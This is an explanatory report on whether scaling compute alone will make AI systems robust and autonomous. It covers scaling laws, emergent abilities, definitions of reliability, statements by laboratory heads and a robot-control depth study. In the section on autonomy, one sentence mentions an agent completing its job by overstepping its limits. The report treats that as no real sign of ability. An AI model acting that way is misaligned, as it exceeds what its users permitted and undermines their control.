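# Will scaling alone make AI systems robust and autonomous? The argument from emergence

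## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word by training on enormous quantities of text. Chatbots run on them, as do AI agents, which take actions for a user, such as editing files or buying things. Developers have made these models much better over the past several years, in large part by enlarging them. This is usually called scaling, which means enlarging a model, its training data or its compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run it) while keeping the recipe the same.

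The systems are still unreliable, and they still need people. An agent may do a task properly on one attempt and botch it on the next, or handle an afternoon's work and lose its way in a month's. Some people who build, fund or write about AI expect scaling to cure these faults too, perhaps quite abruptly, because other abilities have turned up abruptly before. Set out in steps, the argument from emergence runs as follows:

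1. A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. Falling loss has brought abilities that nobody trained the models to have.
3. Some of those abilities arrived suddenly at a certain size, with little sign of them in smaller models.
4. Robustness and autonomy (roughly, coping with changed conditions and finishing long work without help) are abilities of this kind.
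5. So more scale will supply them, without new methods.

Hardly anybody disputes the first step within the range that researchers have measured. Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford deny step 3. According to an explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they argued in 2023 that the jumps come from scoring methods that give no partial credit. Others accept the first three steps but doubt the last, because nobody knows how much more scale the next jump would take. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* asks whether it would take one order of magnitude (a tenfold increase) or a hundred of them. Those who think the field needs new methods reject step 5 outright, and usually step 4 as well. Some also doubt step 2. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report a rival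 explanation, that larger models have mostly become better at using the examples in a prompt, and at following instructions after developers trained them to do so.

Denying step 4 defeats the whole argument, while denying step 3 removes only the claim that progress will be sudden. Smooth progress could still eventually produce robust systems, and it would make their arrival easier to predict.

The boldest statements of this view come from individuals. Fortune (2025) gives the movement's motto as "scale is all you need" and quotes Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI released its model GPT-3 in 2020, gives a fuller version of the argument. Its "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train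 ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. The essay counts robustness among the "blessings of scale".

Spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, is weak evidence that they share this belief. A company that rents out computing has reason to build data centres if customers will pay to run today's models, whatever it expects of later ones. Another LessWrong post, *the biggest bet in history*, nevertheless treats $2.5 trillion of commitments by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as proof that they expect human-level AI soon. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, provides better evidence because he said something close to steps 4 and 5 himself. In Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, a 2024 interview, he describes each scaled-up generation as one in which "things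 will become less fragile". He was talking about fragility, though, and much less about autonomy. According to the interview's own summary, Microsoft prefers assistants to replacements, partly to avoid releasing unreliable autonomous systems too early.

### Parameters, depth, compute and loss

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A large model has billions of them, sometimes trillions. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's predictions. Nobody enters facts by hand, such as that apples grow on trees. The network applies its parameters in layers, one after another, and its depth is the number of layers.

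Training compute depends on the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. About 2N of those operations compute the prediction, and the rest compute how to correct the parameters. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

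At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.3. A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean certainty about every token, which no predictor of human language could have.

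Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss followed a simple curve, a power law:

L = a · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, a is a constant that depends on the data and how it is split into tokens, and α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Their estimate of α was about 0.05, assuming the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

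CSET notes that later work has superseded the exact trend behind the 0.05 figure, and Kaplan and colleagues expected that trend to break down. Their equations began to contradict one another at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and developers had reached that scale by 2022. The general shape of the law has held up better than the numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it in much the same way, with each doubling of model or data size lowering the loss by a few percent.

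The formula predicts loss. It has no term for specific abilities such as arithmetic, booking a flight, or knowing when to stop and ask. Kaplan and colleagues left open how much a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth change in the number "can mask major qualitative improvements". Gwern's essay gives the example of two models, one that guesses at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she" and one that always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference, yet it changes the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. An 11% cut in loss might therefore include a dozen abilities that people care about, or none.

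Similarly, at a fixed number of parameters, a network's depth barely affects its average loss but can determine whether it solves a particular task. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, the loss of a 6-layer network came within 3% of that of a 48-layer network of similar size. But *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, cannot solve below a minimum number of layers. Both findings can be true because a task that needs many steps in sequence may have a hard threshold in depth and still be too rare in ordinary text to noticeably affect average loss.

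### Emergent abilities

The standard definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Taken alone, this definition would also cover an ability that improved gradually from nothing, and CSET points out that it mentions neither suddenness nor surprise. The rest of the paper adds both, describing performance that stays near the level of random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above that level in a way nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. This report includes that unpredictability in its use of "emergent" because it is the condition that matters for forecasting.

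It also makes emergence depend partly on the observer, because whether a line looks flat depends on what the observer chose to plot. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent at all if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. The threshold for an ability isn't fixed either. Wei and colleagues say that better data, architecture or training may bring the ability within reach of smaller models.

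Some people also use "emergence" for any ability that developers did not explicitly train for, whether or not it appears suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues, who come to the subject from complexity science, would reserve the word for cases where a system reorganises itself so that a new and simpler description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does for a mass of molecules. This reorganisation need not be abrupt. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the models qualify as emergent systems, but traces their abilities to the complex dynamics of the network rather than to parameter count alone. We could settle this dispute and still not know whether the next model will be robust.

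A more practical difficulty is that an ability can emerge and still be unreliable. Wei and colleagues looked for performance well above chance. In an example that Krakauer and colleagues repeat, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% in a model with 13 billion parameters to 80% in one with 175 billion. That is a large improvement, but the larger model still gets one sum in five wrong, and robustness depends mostly on removing those errors. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an ability may emerge and then level off below the desired performance, and that some abilities may never emerge. Even so, Jason Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* lists four properties of emergence, one of which is that further scaling should bring out further abilities. That supports step 5 only for someone who already accepts step 4.

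### Robustness, consistency and autonomy

Public debate tends to treat these as one property, "reliability". In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to distinguish several parts of reliability, including consistency, robustness, an agent's ability to predict when it is likely to fail, and limited harm when it does.

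Consistency means getting the same result when the same task is run again. For example, a shop's refund agent is inconsistent if it receives the same request ten times under the same conditions and approves it six times. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0 and one that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1, which is reasonable because people can plan around a machine that never works.

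Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions change. Suppose an agent cancels a subscription every time a customer writes "cancel my subscription" but fails every time a customer writes "end my plan". It is consistent, but it fails the half of its customers who use the second wording. Robustness is measured as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues consider only accidental changes, such as odd phrasing, reordered data or a tool that times out. In the wider sense, robustness also covers changes that an attacker designs, which are likely to be harder to withstand.

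Autonomy is the ability to complete long tasks without human help, within set limits. An assistant might handle each part of an office move correctly every time, however the request is worded, including the quotes from movers, the floor plan and the letter to the landlord. But when it is given the whole move, it stops after the third item and somebody has to tell it what to do next. Researchers often measure autonomy by a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

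Autonomy also has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each action, while a mediocre one can have a lot if its job is simple and nobody supervises it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also separates autonomy from benchmark performance. Autonomy in this sense is permission that developers decide to grant, so more compute cannot supply it. The argument from emergence can only be about autonomy as an ability. An agent that finishes its job by overstepping its limits has not shown that ability.

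Step 4 has some support. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* suggests that what people call emergent capabilities are often improvements in robustness. The smaller model could already do the task with the right prompt, and the larger one does it without careful prompting. If so, scaling has been improving robustness all along. Rabanser and colleagues, however, treat all four parts of reliability as independent of raw capability, and across 15 models they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The two positions may be less opposed than they look, since a model can go from rarely to usually succeeding at a task, which users will notice, while the last failures remain.

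### Three readings of "without new methods"

In this argument, a new method is a change of architecture, training objective or learning procedure, as opposed to more of the same. This definition is ambiguous because people read "the same" in at least three ways.

On the strict reading, developers keep the present architecture and objective and make everything larger. This is close to Gwern's strong hypothesis, and it has the merit of being testable, since one could hold the recipe fixed and train a bigger model. But *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that smooth scaling appeared only after researchers had solved a string of problems with objectives, data, training infrastructure and numerical stability, so the smooth curve is partly a product of that work.

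The middle reading also allows more of today's post-training and inference compute. Post-training is any training after the first pass over text, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a computer can check and training strengthens whatever worked. Inference compute is the computation the model uses while answering, for example on a longer chain of reasoning. Many people moved to this reading in late 2024, after news reports that leading developers had run into trouble with their next models. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes the change of mood and quotes Ilya Sutskever, long the best-known champion of scaling: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." Supporters of this reading seldom mention that it can make step 2 inapplicable. If a laboratory trains a model on thousands of long software tasks and the model becomes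 good at such tasks, it was trained for that ability, whereas step 2 describes abilities that nobody trained for.

The loose reading allows whatever incremental improvements laboratories make. Scott seems to hold something like it, since his case for scale also relies on better training data and more efficient techniques. In declaring the game over, de Freitas also called for models that were safer and more efficient as well as bigger. This reading is probably the most realistic of the three as a forecast about the industry, but it is nearly impossible to refute as a claim about scale. Almost any advance can look incremental once it has worked, unless someone has said beforehand what would count as a new method.

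Suppose that this year's agent can work alone for a week and next year's can work alone for a month, and that the new agent's makers used ten times the compute, much more reinforcement learning and a redesigned memory. On the loose reading, the improvement would be a success for scaling. On the middle reading, that would depend on how much the redesigned memory contributed, which outsiders probably could not find out. On the strict reading, the improvement would be no evidence for scaling until someone had trained the larger model without the extra reinforcement learning and the redesigned memory.

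## The case that more compute will bring sudden competence

Before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, Gwern Branwen expected the gains from scaling to fade. He thought the curves had already started to bend, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many as GPT-2, released the year before, and its loss was about what the trend from much smaller models implied. Given a few worked examples of a task in its prompt, such as unscrambling anagrams, it could also do new ones without further training, which researchers call few-shot learning. Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* to explain why he had changed his mind.

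### Why large networks might lose the faults of small ones

Nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn from examples. Its architecture dated from early 2018, Gwern considered it obsolete, and its only training objective was to predict the next token of internet text. He saw its ability to learn from examples as one of the "blessings of scale", a wider pattern in which the faults of simple networks vanish once the networks are very large and train on enough varied data. Researchers had expected to need complicated architectures and clever algorithms to fix those faults. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists many examples from image recognition, games and robotics, and claims that harder and more varied training produces "ever more human-like performance, generalization, and robustness". Some of the examples, however, concern the stability of training. When Gwern writes that bigger networks learn more stably,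 he means that the training run is less likely to go wrong, which doesn't guarantee that the finished model will behave consistently.

Gwern's explanation is that a large network contains many possible smaller models, and training finds the easy ones first. For example, a network can lower its loss on addition by memorising sums, and Gwern guesses that it could store tens of thousands of them in the space that a general procedure for adding would take up. But the internet contains far more sums than that. With enough data, memorising them takes more space than the general procedure, so the network learns the procedure and can suddenly add numbers it has never seen together. A network that is too small, or that trains too briefly, doesn't learn it. If this is right, it would apply to robustness too, because a model that relies on superficial cues fails when the wording changes, and one that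 has learned the underlying procedure is less likely to. Gwern offers this as a suggestion, and says that researchers still debate why large networks generalise so well.

Gwern also argues from what models still have to learn. He measures prediction error in bits per character, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings it down to about 5, learning vocabulary brings it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. The remaining mistakes are rare, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after describing her as alive. Fixing a mistake like that lowers the average error by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits, more than 0.4 below the models of the time. He reasons that this gap had to contain everything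 the models still got wrong, so a model that closed it would no longer make such mistakes.

The argument gives good reason to expect reliability from scale, since unreliability consists largely of rare mistakes that matter a lot. Gwern compares them to the one bad decision, among the millions in a lifetime, that lands somebody in jail. Their rarity is also a reason for doubt, because a mistake that adds only a ten-thousandth of a bit to the average loss gives training very little to correct. *The Scaling Hypothesis* raises several versions of this worry. There might not be enough text in the world to teach the subtle things, the network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or the necessary increase in size might be 100 orders of magnitude. Gwern calls the theory "logically impeccable" but says that it never convinced him. GPT-3 convinced him, so his case depends mostly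 on the historical record.

### The Bitter Lesson

The evidence predates language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". In chess, researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning by self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-built detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first and then held the field back. Sutton thinks this happens because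 computation keeps getting cheaper, which makes methods designed around today's supply obsolete.

People often cite Sutton's essay in support of scaling language models, and it does support part of the argument from emergence. Anyone who tries to make an agent reliable by hand-coding rules should expect to lose to a more general method eventually. But in each of Sutton's examples, the winner was a new method, not a larger version of the losing one. Search replaced hand-written chess knowledge, and statistical models replaced phonetic rules. A developer could accept everything the essay teaches about what kind of method to look for and still think that today's language models are the wrong thing to scale.

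Sutton himself is unpersuaded by language models, according to Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the chief executive of Anthropic. Patel paraphrases Sutton as objecting that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn how to use Excel. If the models do need them, laboratories may be "scaling the wrong thing". Patel cautions that this may not be exactly Sutton's view, but it fits the end of *The Bitter Lesson*, where Sutton asks for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered.

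### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Dario Amodei, who worked on the early GPT models at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, says the first surprise came with GPT-2. He told Patel that GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of fiction, and that getting better at predicting that fiction did little for its performance on other text. GPT-2 trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. Amodei remembers that the model could continue a list of house prices and floor areas, doing a rough linear regression that it had never seen. He credits the breadth of the new data. People will reasonably disagree about whether training on a wider range of text counts as scaling or as a change of method.

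The step to GPT-3 was cleaner, because OpenAI changed little except the size of the model and the amount of text. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73. Gwern asks what a further fall of 30% might bring if halving the loss had brought so much. He appears to have mixed his units. His 3.3 comes from a base-2 logarithm, while the formula behind the 1.73 follows Kaplan and colleagues, who used natural logarithms. In natural units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, and the fall was about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, because a smaller improvement in loss was enough to bring few-shot learning, and the next thousandfold increase in compute, which he expected to lower the loss to about 1.24, would be a step of roughly the same size. He wrote that he didn't know what that step would add and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

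OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It was much better than GPT-3 at most things, but it is much weaker evidence for scale because OpenAI did not publish its size, training data or training details. Jason Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* uses it to make a narrower point about prediction. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's losses from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but Wei says that researchers cannot predict certain other behaviours even from a model with half the compute. On some tasks, performance got worse over several model sizes and then rose sharply. He gives chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, as another example. It makes large models much better but small models worse, because their reasoning becomes muddled, so researchers who tested it only on small models would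 have abandoned it.

Wei lists four properties that make emergent abilities worth attention:

1. Nobody can easily predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.
2. The people training the model did not specify them, since they only asked it to predict the next word.
3. Nobody knows how many there are, because nobody has tested every possible task.
4. Further scaling should bring out more of them.

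The first three describe what had happened by the time he wrote, and the fourth is a forecast. The forecast is fair, because if models keep gaining abilities that nobody looked for, the next one will probably have some too. But the first property limits its use. If smaller models give no sign of which abilities are coming, they give no sign that robustness is one of them.

### Weaknesses that went away

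Supporters of scaling fill this gap by induction. Experts have repeatedly called some weakness of neural networks fundamental, and the weakness has then disappeared, so it would be rash to assume that the remaining ones will last. This argument rests on real examples, and it is probably the most persuasive part of the case for people who have followed the field for a long time.

The example that most favours scale comes from reinforcement learning. In a September 2025 blog post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled the conventional wisdom that reinforcement learning did not scale. Two of his researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, decided to scale it up anyway and see where it broke. Their work led to the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Altman was paying tribute to his own staff, so he had no reason to dwell on what else they had changed,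 but by his account they set out to test scale and the method held up.

Go provides an example that bears more directly on robustness. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, yet it suffered from what its makers called delusions, in which it badly misjudged a position. Its 2017 successor, AlphaZero, played at a superhuman level without them, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern credits a bigger network and "a richer signal". The richer signal reflects a change in training, since AlphaGo had started from human games and AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. To attribute the improvement to size, one would need to know how an equally large network performed when trained the old way.

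A third supposed weakness was the lack of a body. Many people thought that a machine could not properly learn language from text alone, without acting in the world that the words describe. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026) that the success of language models was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. He suggests that language may contain more information about the world than linguists thought, in which case the models only needed enough text. But he also thinks that some of the models' grounding comes from the people who rate their answers during reinforcement learning. These people live in the world, and each time they approve or reject an answer, a little of their experience reaches the model. If that matters much, the models' success came partly from post-training and not from scale alone.

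Of these three weaknesses, one disappeared mainly because developers made a system larger. The other two also took changes in training. Those two cases are evidence that weaknesses can be fixed, and perhaps that they tend to be fixed quickly, but they don't support the last step of the argument from emergence, which is that scaling will fix the next weakness without new methods.

Examples of sudden competence are also subject to selection bias. Hassabis told the Stanford audience about DeepMind's first attempts to teach a program to play Pong, the simplest of the 1970s Atari games, from the 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months it lost 21–0. Money was running out, and he began to wonder whether they had started 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, then several points, then whole games. We know this story because the program worked. If the company had run out of money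 while the program was still losing 21–0, Hassabis would not have been invited to Stanford to talk about it.

The same selection bias affects lists of weaknesses that have vanished. Suppose someone in 2020 had listed 20 things that neural networks could not do, and 15 of those weaknesses had since disappeared. We could then say that three quarters of such weaknesses disappear within six years or so, and check whether the other five had anything in common. A list compiled from memory today will include the 15 but leave out most of the five, so we can't use it to calculate a rate. We also couldn't tell from it whether the remaining weaknesses were, for instance, all failures of consistency.

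Dated lists of AI systems' weaknesses would help test whether scaling alone removes them. Hassabis gave one in December 2025 on Google DeepMind's own podcast. He said that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still made trivial mistakes when a simple question was phrased in a certain way. They also could not play a decent game of chess, often answered when they should have said they were unsure, and stopped learning once they were released. He called the first weakness a lack of consistency, and said it was one of the main things separating current systems from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In a few years, researchers should be able to check which of these weaknesses are gone and ask what the developers changed in each case.

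### What one more nine is worth

All of this treats robustness as one more ability that may or may not turn up. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggests a closer connection. As the previous section mentioned, he thinks that an apparently new ability is often an old one that has become dependable. He supports this with an analogy to chip factories, where a wafer goes through hundreds or thousands of steps and an error at any of them can ruin it. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting through n steps is

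P = p^n

At 99.9% per step, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 36.8% of the time. At 99.99%, which engineers would call four nines instead of three, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Someone who tested only whole tasks would see a model go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, and might well report a new ability. Someone who tested single steps would see an improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point. On this account, emergence and growing reliability are the same process, observed at different distances. (It also means that the jump comes partly from the choice of what to measure, which critics of emergence have made the centre of their case.)

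The formula applies to autonomy as well. The number of steps at which a model has an even chance of finishing a task is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the tasks it can finish ten times longer. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right can manage about 690 steps, and one that gets 99.99% right about 6,900. If scale can reduce errors this far, models should become able to do long, unsupervised work without anybody having to invent a method for it. This is the most attractive version of the argument from emergence, because it explains why progress would look like a sudden jump without assuming a mysterious one.

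Lambert's arithmetic shows the value of another nine of accuracy per step, but not how much compute it would take. If errors per step fell only as fast as the loss does, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, one more nine would take 20 such increases, which is more compute than anyone will ever be able to buy. Errors on a particular task need not follow the average loss, and they may fall much faster. But it doesn't follow from the scaling laws that they will, and Lambert doesn't claim so. In Interconnects, he is rather sceptical about agents. He notes that they start from a lower accuracy than word prediction does, expects most of their progress to come from better systems and products built around the models, and says he has no idea why people associate them with scaling laws.

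The p^n calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A reader of Lambert's newsletter commented that a 1% error rate could arise in several ways. The model might be slightly unsure at every step and sometimes get unlucky, which more training, or several attempts at each answer, ought to fix. One step in a hundred might be really difficult, which calls for a more capable model. Or the model might lack a particular skill and fail whenever it needs it. For example, an agent might process invoices perfectly except that it misreads dates written in the American order. It would get every batch of British invoices right and every batch of American ones wrong, so p^n would be a poor predictor of its success on a long job, and making it a little surer of each word would not help. The reader thought that some of these faults would disappear with the next increase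 in scale, some would need specific training, and some might be too deep for either. He suspected that additional training had cured one of them in OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which would make it another weakness that disappeared with a change of method.

Even the favourable case covers only part of robustness. Getting every step right under normal conditions is mostly a matter of consistency. Lambert's remark about prompting is closer to robustness in the strict sense, since a model that no longer needs careful wording has become less sensitive to changes in its input. Neither has much bearing on resistance to an attacker who searches for the one input that still fails, because the attacker can use that input however rare it is.

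### What the heads of the laboratories say

Hardly anyone who runs a leading laboratory has recently defended the argument on the strict reading of "without new methods". Amodei sounds like a possible exception. He told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute", that clever techniques don't matter very much, and neither does the feeling that "we need a new method to do something". He says a few things do matter: the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of technical measures that keep the calculations numerically stable. He counts both next-word prediction and reinforcement learning as suitable objectives. Anthropic finds that performance on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of training time, much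 as other companies have reported for mathematics contests.

This is the middle reading, and it makes the hypothesis compatible with many different developments. Adding reinforcement learning to a language model changed its training objective, but Amodei counts the results as support because a scalable objective was on his list. A different architecture might also count as support if it were numerically stable. Few results could conflict with the hypothesis, which is part of why he says he has seen little that does.

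Patel pressed him on the weak point of the middle reading, asking why companies are building practice environments to teach models Slack if the models really are learning to generalise. Amodei replied that the environments serve the same purpose as GPT-2's web pages, which is to cover so much variety that the model begins to cope with things outside it. He said skills already carry over from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. He gave a 90% chance of having what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and his main technical doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars. The same week, however, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that he buys compute cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

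Altman comes close to denying that there will be a jump at all. In *Three Observations*, a post from February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more brings "continuous and predictable gains". Each tenfold increase would then add about as much as the last. He expects the surprise to be in the economic value of those gains, which he thinks grows far faster than intelligence. His example was a software agent that could do most of what a fairly junior engineer does on tasks of up to a couple of days. He still expected it to need a lot of supervision and to be "surprisingly bad" at some things. In *The Gentle Singularity*, that June, he described the insights behind GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3 as hard-won and said that they "will take us very far". So he credits new methods with the progress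 so far and expects to need fewer of them from now on. That also puts him near the middle reading, though he looks forward to AI systems helping to find better algorithms, which would move him to the loose reading.

People on both sides quote Hassabis. At a summit in December 2025 he argued for scaling current systems as far as possible, because scaling would at least be a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety" of it, as The Hans India's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* reports. The same month he told Google DeepMind's podcast that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and that he would bet on needing both. The two remarks are compatible, since he can think scaling might be enough while expecting that it won't be. In an interview alongside Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, which OODA Loop excerpts, he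 said AGI might require "one or two more new breakthroughs". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes his forecast of AGI around 2030, possibly 2029, to his growing belief that the industry has found the right technical path. That path may still require a breakthrough or two, so on balance he supports the loose reading at most. His position is close to what Gwern in 2020 called DeepMind's "weak scaling hypothesis", that researchers must first find the right algorithms and can then scale them up.

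All three executives have a stake in the outcome. Hassabis, whose own company competes with his peers' companies for customers, told the Stanford audience that some of them were "way too certain" and suggested that the need to raise money might explain some of what the public hears.

Even Gwern's prediction was less strict than his hypothesis, because it added new kinds of data and a second training objective to a larger network. At the end of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in 2020, he wondered whether GPT-3 would start a race towards a model 100 times the size, trained on video, images and robotics data as well as text, and used as the core of a reinforcement learning agent that practised on thousands of tasks such as coding. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes", and he deserves credit for the forecast. But Hassabis, who was by then working with a very similar system, still counted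 consistency among the missing pieces.

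## Sudden gains from deeper and larger networks in robot control

Developers of language models rarely change only a model's size, so it is hard to tell what size alone contributed. Researchers who train simulated robots can isolate the effect of size more easily because their networks are small and need little compute. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) took a control method whose networks usually have about four layers, settled on a recipe, and then increased the depth to as many as 1,024 layers. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, and some robots began to move in quite new ways. This is probably the closest experimental match to the claim that added depth brings sudden competence.

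### Learning without rewards

Reinforcement learning normally depends on a reward, such as points in a game. On a hard task the reward comes so rarely that each attempt teaches the network very little, and many researchers doubted that such thin feedback could train a large network from scratch. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which dates from 2022, does without rewards and without demonstrations. It works in a loop:

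1. The agent receives a goal, such as a spot in a maze, and tries to reach it. At first it mostly flails.
2. The computer stores a record of every state the agent was in and every action it took.
3. A network called the critic receives one moment from that record, along with a set of other states. One of these came later in the same attempt, and the rest come from different attempts. The critic learns to pick out the one that followed.
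4. A second network, the actor, learns to choose the actions that the critic links most closely to the goal.
5. The improved actor tries again and reaches new places, which gives the critic better records.

Here, the agent also learns from failed attempts. If it aims for the north corner but ends up in the east one, it has still learned something about getting to the east corner.

The critic represents each combination of state and action as a point in an abstract space, and each possible goal as another point. If d₊ is the distance to the state that really followed, and d_j is the distance to each state in the set (including that one), the critic gives the right answer the probability

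p = e^(−d₊) / Σ e^(−d_j)

and training minimises −ln p. A language model's loss has the same form, with possible next tokens in place of possible later states. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of objective, which asks the network to choose among options rather than to estimate a quantity, may be one reason the method scales.

### Where the jumps came

The study covers ten tasks in a physics simulator. A four-legged "ant" crosses mazes, a humanoid walks to a target with or without walls in the way, and an arm pushes or picks up objects. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends at its goal. Wang and colleagues trained networks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on every task, repeating the main comparison with five random seeds (different random starting points for training) and most of the other experiments with three. Wang and colleagues report these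 scores, among others:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The largest proportional improvements came on the tasks with the lowest starting scores. On Humanoid Big Maze, the score rose about a thousandfold, but the agent still spent only 6% of its time at the goal. The 64-layer agent spent more than half its time at the goal on only two of the ten tasks.

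Wang and colleagues call the depth at which performance jumps the critical depth. It was 8 layers on Ant Big Maze and 64 on Humanoid U-Maze. They found it by testing networks of increasing depth, doubling the number of layers each time, so a critical depth of 64 means that the jump came somewhere between 33 and 64 layers.

The humanoid's behaviour changed too. With 4 layers it fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-Maze, where a wall stands between the robot and its goal, the 64-layer agent tended to collapse while trying to get round the wall, even though its score had already jumped. With 256 layers it learned to fold forward and lever itself over the wall, or to sit on top and wriggle across. Nobody had trained it to do either. (Whether this is the kind of competence a customer wants is another matter. Someone who asks a robot to go to the kitchen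 may prefer that it doesn't climb over the sofa.)

Making the networks wider also helped, but much less. On the three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two, an 8-layer network of ordinary width beat even the widest 4-layer network, which had eight times as many units per layer. That wide network had about 35 million parameters, while a 32-layer network of ordinary width had only about 2 million, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth. (Wang and colleagues state this rule the other way round, but their own figures show that this is a mistake.) The result is therefore evidence for the benefit of depth specifically, and weaker evidence for the benefit of size in general. Deeper networks also take longer to train. Training took 134 hours with 1,024 layers in the critic and about 3 hours with 4.

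### Why another layer might help

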